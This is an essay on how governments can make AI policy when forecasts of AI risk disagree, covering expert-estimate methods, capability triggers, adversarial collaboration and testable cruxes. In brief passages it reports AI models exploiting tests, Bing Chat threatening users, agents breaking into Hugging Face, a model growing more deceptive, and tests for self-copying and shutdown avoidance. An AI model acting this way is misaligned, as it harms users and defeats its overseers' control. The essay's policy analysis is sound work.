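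Both methods would give the same answer if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. They would also justify an equally expensive defence against alien invasion, so people would end up arguing about which disasters to include. The maximin result is also easy to reverse. If restricting AI could itself lead to the full loss of 1,000, for example by leaving everyone dependent on one faulty system, the worst outcome under the restriction would be a loss of 1,020, and the restriction would fail the maximin test.

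### Separating evidence from ignorance

A better tool might give the range of probabilities that the evidence allows instead of a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) explains one that statisticians developed decades ago. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The probability of rolling a star is at least one in six, because you have seen one star. It could be as high as four in six, because the three hidden sides could all have stars. Someone who wants a single probability might say one in three, the share of stars on the sides you have seen.

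Lohn asks an expert for three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe ($C$), the evidence against it ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is the strength of the evidence for the claim, $C$. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, $C+I$. The implied probability is $C/(C+N)$.

This can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and a worried group put it at 25 per cent. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05 per cent, and so agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but differ about the evidence against it. The sceptics might think they have a good deal of evidence against it ($N$ of about 50 per cent), while the worried group thinks it has almost none ($N$ of 0.15 per cent).

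The method can be tried on the invented problem above. Take a worried expert whose implied probability is 10 per cent and a sceptic whose implied probability is 0.01 per cent, and suppose that the first claims to know much less than the second. If they worked independently, their evidence for a catastrophe combines as

$$C=C_1C_2+C_1I_2+I_1C_2,$$

which counts the cases where both see evidence for it, or where one does and the other doesn't know. The evidence against combines in the same way. Where one expert has evidence for and the other against, they conflict. Under the version called Yager's rule, the conflict counts as ignorance.

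| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| Sceptic | 0.005% | 49.995% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Combined | 0.5% | 54% | 45.5% | 0.9% |

The combined Belief is 0.5 per cent and the Plausibility is 46 per cent. The cheapest rule has a threshold of 0.001 per cent, so a government could adopt it on the positive evidence alone. The rule that costs 1 has a threshold of 1 per cent, which lies between Belief and Plausibility, so whether to adopt it remains in dispute.

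The result depends heavily on how much the sceptic claims to know. If the sceptic admitted to 90 per cent ignorance instead of 50 per cent, while keeping the same implied probability of 0.01 per cent, the combined probability would rise from 0.9 to 4.8 per cent and the rule would look worthwhile. An official who heard only "10 per cent" and "0.01 per cent" would not have known to ask the sceptic how good the evidence against a catastrophe was.

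The rule that costs 20 is justified only if the probability is at least 20 per cent. Both experts consider a probability of 20 per cent far too high, but the Plausibility is 46 per cent. Lohn expects such "alarmingly large" figures to encourage more aggressive policy. Plausibility alone shouldn't justify such policy, because even a silly claim has a Plausibility of 100 per cent if nobody has examined it.

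The answer can also depend heavily on the method used to combine expert estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15 and 20 per cent and admit no ignorance. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. The older Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict between the experts and rescales the rest, gives 4.2 per cent for both. Lohn concedes that the methods can produce strange results, and that the experts are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". His practical advice still holds. Officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

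### Preparing for harm from any source

Narayanan and Kapoor propose making society more resilient. They divide the measures into four groups and think people on every side of the debate could accept the first three. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skill, for instance by funding research on AI's risks and hiring technical staff in government. The third includes early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and requirements to report accidents. The fourth contains measures that might backfire with a superintelligence, such as encouraging open releases.

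In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of measures that don't depend on a forecast. When worms began to spread across the internet, software makers paid people to report faults and got better at distributing repairs, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. During that transition, teenagers could for a time bring down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect trouble again for hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological weapons, governments can make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI.

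Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient. They think other developers catch up with the leading models within months, so limits on access would only briefly delay the spread of powerful AI, and enforcing them would take increasingly intrusive measures.

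Some people who reject their premise accept much of this. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes their picture of AI but grants that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a dangerous technology makes good defences more urgent.

Resilience cannot make every harm recoverable. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but nobody recovers from extinction or from a permanent loss of control over AI. Resilience does make some of the routes to those outcomes harder, because defences that protect a power grid from human attackers also protect it from an AI system. Where resilience doesn't block the route, a government would have to prevent the harm in other ways.

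### Acting when tests show a danger

A commitment triggered by an observed ability doesn't depend on predicting when that ability will arrive. A company might promise, for example, to add safeguards before release if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Several companies did roughly this in 2025. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the companies' tests couldn't rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, so they released the models with extra protections. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year on how they would manage such risks.

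People who disagree about when strong AI will arrive can agree on a trigger, a level of ability at which the government will act, because it commits them to little if that ability never appears. But the trigger has to come early enough to leave time to respond. At the recent pace, models' time horizons double about every four months, so a government that needs a year to respond will face models with horizons eight times as long as when the trigger was reached. If it wants safeguards in place by the time models can do a month's work, about 167 hours, it should set the trigger at about 21 hours. Setting a trigger therefore requires a forecast, but only of the next year or so, which is the kind that capability curves support best.

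A trigger is also only as reliable as its test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise and exploit tests more often. Most of the companies' commitments are voluntary.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait for conclusive data. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policy. People from different camps worked on it, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton as senior advisers.

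The invented rule that costs 1 shows how much waiting might be worth. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 10 per cent, and a year's research would reveal which.

- If the government adopts the rule now, its average gain is $\tfrac12(-0.99)+\tfrac12(9)\approx4.0$.
- If it waits, and adopts the rule only if the danger proves high, its average gain is $\tfrac12(9)=4.5$, provided that nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

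Waiting is therefore worth about 0.5, half the cost of the rule. But if a share $d$ of the avoidable loss would occur during that year, the gain from waiting falls to $4.5-5d$. When $d$ is above about 10 per cent, the government does better to act at once. A rule that it could easily repeal would be even better, which is why the worry about entrenching bad rules matters.

Much of the academic dispute is about what governments should do while the evidence is poor. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks if they pursue "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones, including a classification of the risks and research on how much AI adds to each one.

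*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened users, and the company never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it.

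They add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that five of the article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, one of them as Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later carried a note that several authors had affiliations it did not list. The history and the undisclosed ties are good reasons to check the argument carefully, but neither refutes it, and people have also asked for more evidence when there was too little.

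The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules. They don't use the lack of evidence to justify a ban. Bommasani and his colleagues had also called for incident reports and monitoring, but didn't say what regulators should do about them. Bommasani then helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommends public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks governments to get such reports from leading developers. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts anything.

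### The case for restricting early

Supporters of early restriction point out that governments are slow. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the capacity to govern a transformative AI will take years to build, so society can't wait until somebody has developed one. *Radical Optionality* similarly warns that uncertainty tempts governments to delay and that delay has its own risks. Both points justify hiring inspectors and drafting laws now, but limiting what companies may build is a further step. The best reason for it is that some losses are permanent, while a government can lift an unnecessary limit later.

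Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments readily lift limits on AI. They ask supporters how far they would go, and whether they would require approval for every new model or control where researchers may travel. But their own example is partly reassuring, because it shows that limits can be reversed. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and officials later rolled back these restrictions, which had been a damaging mistake, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

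They also qualify their rejection. They think delaying a new model's release could help if companies let defenders test it first, and they call American chip export controls a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

### Which recent measures need a forecast

Several measures of 2025 and 2026 can be sorted by what an official has to assume in order to support them.

| Measure | Example | What an official has to assume |
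|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | California's SB 53 | Companies know things about their models that the public needs to know |
| Outside audits | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | Outsiders will notice things that a company misses or keeps quiet |
| Capability thresholds | Companies' safety frameworks | Tests will detect a dangerous ability in time |
| Thresholds of computing power | The EU's AI Act | Dangerous abilities take a great deal of computing power |
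| A ban on superintelligence | The open statement of October 2025 | The danger justifies the cost of enforcing the ban |

In California, disclosure rules proved easier to agree on than required precautions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass casualties, and asked for rules "rooted in science and fact". In September 2025, after the California report, he signed SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could vote for it. An opinion piece on the South African news site ITWeb expresses doubt that "superintelligence" means anything clear, but it also demands independent tests, incident reports and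 penalties for preventable failures.

Audits don't require a forecast either, but auditors need access to the company. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic because the company agreed, and the public saw only a redacted report. A law could let auditors give a regulator the findings they aren't allowed to publish. That would address Anthropic's concern about competitors without leaving everyone else to rely on METR's word.

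The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in for ability. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Checking that number doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but the threshold quickly becomes outdated. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after about two years a developer could match the ability of a model at the threshold with a tenth of the computing power, and the presumption wouldn't apply. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or test for abilities directly.

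Calls to stop or slow development depend most on a judgement about the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Even if nobody can build a superintelligence, such a ban would stop some ordinary and useful systems, because a government would have to enforce it on earlier models without knowing how close they are to superintelligence. To justify that loss, the government would need an estimate of the danger, and nobody can yet defend one.

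## What evidence would settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity and had them look for events that would change one another's minds (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). In this method, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would count.

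The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 below 1 per cent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers. They were recommended by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates,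 three said they did so because of the political response to GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also agreed that strong AI was possible. The median sceptic thought it 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant said 88 per cent. The study therefore can't show what would persuade someone like Landgrebe, who thinks nobody can build such a machine.

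### The best crux they found

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on a few dozen. For each of these, participants estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The most useful crux was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world.

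Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

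Blake gave the finding a 15 per cent chance and Yael 31.5 per cent, which the study combines into about 22 per cent. The gap they should expect afterwards is

$$0.222\times30.3+0.778\times19.2\approx21.7\text{ points},$$

one point less than before. On the study's own logarithmic measure, the gap shrinks by about 5 per cent.

An alarming result from METR would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if METR found nothing and Yael became slightly less worried. The median sceptic was more responsive than Blake and would have raised their estimate from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but gave such a result only a 1 per cent chance.

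The 5 per cent figure measures how much the participants expected to learn. A surprise could teach them much more, so the figure doesn't show that evidence can't change their minds. By the laws of probability, a sceptic who assigns a probability of 0.1 per cent can give at most a 10 per cent chance to ever reaching 1 per cent, because someone who expected to be persuaded would already be less sceptical.

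They also considered only one crux at a time. If ten unrelated cruxes each closed 5 per cent of the gap, together they would close about 40 per cent. Real cruxes overlap, so the total would probably be smaller.

### Why the two groups stayed apart

Different news would change each group's estimates. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 to 6 per cent if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own. The median sceptic would not change their estimate in response. Sceptics would learn most from hearing that the median superforecaster's estimate had risen to 5 per cent. It is reasonable to expect people whose judgement you trust to have good reasons for changing their minds, but nobody will change their mind if everyone waits for their own side to move first.

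Some popular topics had almost no bearing on the estimates of extinction risk. Average growth of 4 per cent a year in the American economy, or a law requiring tests before release, would not have changed the median in either group. Another leap in AI's ability is also unlikely to end the argument. The sceptics saw a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group saw a 10 per cent chance. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one problem on the list. Even if the claim met the question's terms, by the participants' own account the median sceptic would move from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant from 24 to 20 per cent.

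Part of the dispute is about speed. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. Little that happens by 2030 could show whether 2045 or 2450 is the better estimate.

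The concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a cleverer species has often wiped out others, and they trusted arguments with several steps. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see a dangerous ability demonstrated. This is a good reason to fund demonstrations, which can persuade people whom theory can't.

The answers are unstable. One question concerned two AI disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to think, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such disasters was 37 per cent. When they had an hour, it was 17 per cent, which was lower than their estimate for a future without the disasters.

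Vague wording also made the disagreement harder to settle. Participants forecast whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it showed one of several kinds of power-seeking, including hacking on its own initiative. The concerned group gave this a 30 per cent chance by 2030 and the sceptics 5 per cent. In July 2026 OpenAI moved to contain the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. One judge might count that, and another might say that stopping some agents isn't the same as disabling a system. If the two groups had different events in mind, they disagreed partly about what the question meant.

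Their failure to converge isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

### Predictions that both sides share

In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, organised the statement. He, Larsen and Kapoor had attended a two-day workshop that July where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Some of the predictions in the statement can already be compared with events.

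They thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 suggest that their forecast was not too bold.

They also said that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They had in mind rare but spectacular failures, such as a model that gets lost on the airline's website and then claims to have bought the ticket. OpenAI's records of its own research fit this so far. Without help, its models finished 86 per cent of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. If ten errands each independently had that chance of success, all ten would succeed only 22 per cent of the time.

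Other predictions look less secure. One was that AI would speed up AI research before strong AGI arrives, "but not dramatically so". If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, that may already be wrong, though no one defined "dramatically". Another was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, so the accuracy of this prediction may depend on whether mathematics counts as science and how much people helped.

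Kokotajlo has moved away from the position he shared with his co-authors, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. His median date was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 in the joint statement, but by late 2026 he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

The statement's cautious wording makes some of its predictions almost impossible to get wrong. An event that somebody called "possible" can fail to happen without refuting them. More importantly, a prediction that both sides share can't show which side is right. If $A$ and $B$ are two views and $E$ is something that happens, then

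$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

If benchmark saturation was 90 per cent likely under both views, the likelihood ratio is 1, so observing saturation does not change the odds between them.

The two sides disagree about some things that people could observe. The *AI 2027* team thinks somebody will probably fix failures like the flight-booking one within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. An AI agent as dependable as a good travel agent by 2030 would favour the *AI 2027* team's view. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. That commitment is clear, but a government would need evidence earlier.

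### What success and failure can show

A single working machine would refute the claim that nobody can build strong AI, but no number of failures can prove it. How much the failures count depends on how soon believers expected success. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that strong AI is possible or impossible. If it is possible, engineers have a 3 per cent chance of building it in any given year. After 20 years of failure, the chance that it is impossible has risen only to

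$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.97^{20}}\approx65\%.$$

With a 20 per cent chance each year, it would rise to about 99 per cent. Long failure is strong evidence against the claim that strong AI would come soon, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it is possible.

A clear break in a rising trend would refute the forecast that it will continue, but another year of growth would mean only that any limit lies higher up. Even a slowdown can be ambiguous. METR's time horizon would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to about 320 hours a year later if it kept doubling every four months. A reading of about 130 hours would fit a ceiling at 200 hours and a return to the slower pace of earlier years equally well. A reading below 80 hours, meaning less than one doubling in a year, would be hard to reconcile with either pace.

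Good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about how stronger ones will behave. Bad behaviour doesn't prove that stronger models will misbehave, since their makers may learn from it. But it refutes a maker's claim that its current methods are enough to prevent such behaviour.

### A test for each crux

The table applies these points to four cruxes. The thresholds and dates are proposals that no side has accepted. The labels "impossible", "speculative" and "curves" stand for the three views.

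| Crux | What each view expects | What would count against it | By when | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Impossible: machines fail when conditions change in ways nobody prepared them for. Speculative: reliable general work is decades away. Curves: untested abilities rise too. | Impossible and speculative: an AI does a varied office job for a year as well as a competent employee. Curves: results on tasks needing judgement stay flat while horizons on checkable tasks keep doubling. | End of 2029 | Very strong in mathematics and programming, weaker on tasks that need judgement |
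| Continued growth | Impossible: growth stops short of human level. Speculative: growth may continue, but its effects come slowly. Curves: horizons double every four to seven months. | Impossible: 80% success on unfamiliar month-long projects. Speculative: rapid growth quickly transforms most workplaces. Curves: a horizon below 80 hours. | September 2027 for the curves, end of 2029 for the others | About 40 hours in September 2026, with no clear slowdown |
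| Research feedback | Impossible: people always have to direct the work. Speculative: limits outside the machine hold progress back. Curves: AI speeds up its own development, perhaps explosively. | Impossible: AI runs a successful research programme alone. Speculative: progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in staff or chips. Curves: AI does most of the research, yet progress is no faster. | End of 2028 | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled by METR's estimate, which is not robust |
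| Predictable conduct | Impossible: the question never arises for strong AI. Speculative: people can keep control without predicting everything. Curves: nobody can yet show that a stronger model will be safe. | Impossible: only strong AI itself. Speculative: models repeatedly defeat controls that experts had called sufficient. Curves: forecasts published before training prove right for several generations of models. | End of 2028 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor |

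The growth test is the easiest to run but provides the least evidence about danger. The test of research feedback matters more to the *AI 2027* team than to their opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned self-improving AI in their original essay, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say that their view of the dispute's cruxes is quite different from Alexander's. So a positive result might not change their minds unless the faster progress also overcame obstacles in the outside world.

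### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

Even a well-designed test can't settle the disagreement if people change what it means afterwards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people argued about whether it was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had just published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, said it wasn't claiming that the model was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* that Gary Marcus disputed that it was.

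The answer depends on the definition of AGI. Astra probably meets Fisher and Severini's loose standard, because it matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and the evidence falls well short of that. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. The joint statement in Asterisk has a stricter definition still, under which "strong AGI" must learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top people, and do virtually everything they can do faster and more cheaply.

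Believers in AGI can lower the standard to announce success, and sceptics can raise it each time a machine succeeds. But rejecting a test isn't always cheating, because people sometimes discover that it measured less than they had thought. It matters whether they say so before or after a machine passes. Ten months before Astra's release, Narayanan and Kapoor signed a statement allowing that a system could score high on ARC-AGI-3 without being strong AGI, so they can discount such scores without changing their standard. Anyone who called the test decisive and now discounts the scores should explain why.

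Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that people might not know whether they had built AGI even afterwards, because the concept is too imprecise. They regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so no laboratory test could establish it. That is a good reason to bet on whether AI can do particular jobs or has particular abilities, rather than on whether it is AGI.

Rosenberg and colleagues settle the definition another way. They count "powerful AI" as achieved when more than 60 per cent of a named panel of American economists agree that it outperforms people in over 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. Because the panel is already named, neither side could choose new judges after seeing the result, though economists may not be the best judges of AI.

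Clear definitions would remove only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about dates and risks.

### What each side should say in advance

To make a useful commitment, a person names an event, a judge and a deadline. They also give the event's probability and say how the result would change their estimate or the policy they support.

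People who think strong AI is impossible could name the least impressive job they are sure no machine will ever do reliably. Landgrebe and Smith's claim about changing surroundings would become testable if they specified the surroundings, how long the machine had to cope with them and how many errors it could make. They should also say whether the machine's success would refute their mathematics or only show that the job was easier than they had thought.

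Narayanan and Kapoor have made two testable predictions. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This seems to count against the second prediction, but donors may be glad they gave. A fairer test would use choices that people regret once they know all the facts, though researchers would need an ethical way to run it.

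People who say the danger is too speculative to justify costly rules could also name a finding that would make it less speculative, and they should say which restriction they would then accept. A good candidate is a positive result on METR's test of whether an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because the sceptics in the 2023 study said this would raise their median estimate of the danger tenfold.

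Those who trust the curves should say what would make them worry less. If METR found none of these dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 25 to about 23 per cent. Such a small change is consistent, because they had given METR only a one-in-four chance of finding those abilities. But a critic may fairly ask what they expect to see before a catastrophe, and by when. If they expect no warning, they should say so, because a decade without warning signs would then do little to reassure them.

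Sarma and colleagues propose another trigger for governments, which is that AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. This trigger needs a definition too. AI now helps with most of Anthropic's research tasks but completes none of them autonomously, so a minister could say either that the trigger was met long ago or that it is far from being met.

### Questions that evidence can't settle

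Even perfect forecasts would leave some of the dispute unresolved. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. In the 2023 study, one sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die.

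The joint statement also shows that people who disagree about AI's future can agree on policy. It says companies should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. It also says governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such improvement would lead to superintelligence.

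No experiment can decide who should bear the burden of proof. A company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas it can usually sell new software without such proof, and the authorities step in after the software does harm. Better evidence would show how dangerous an AI model is, but voters and legislators would still have to choose which rule to apply while the evidence is incomplete.
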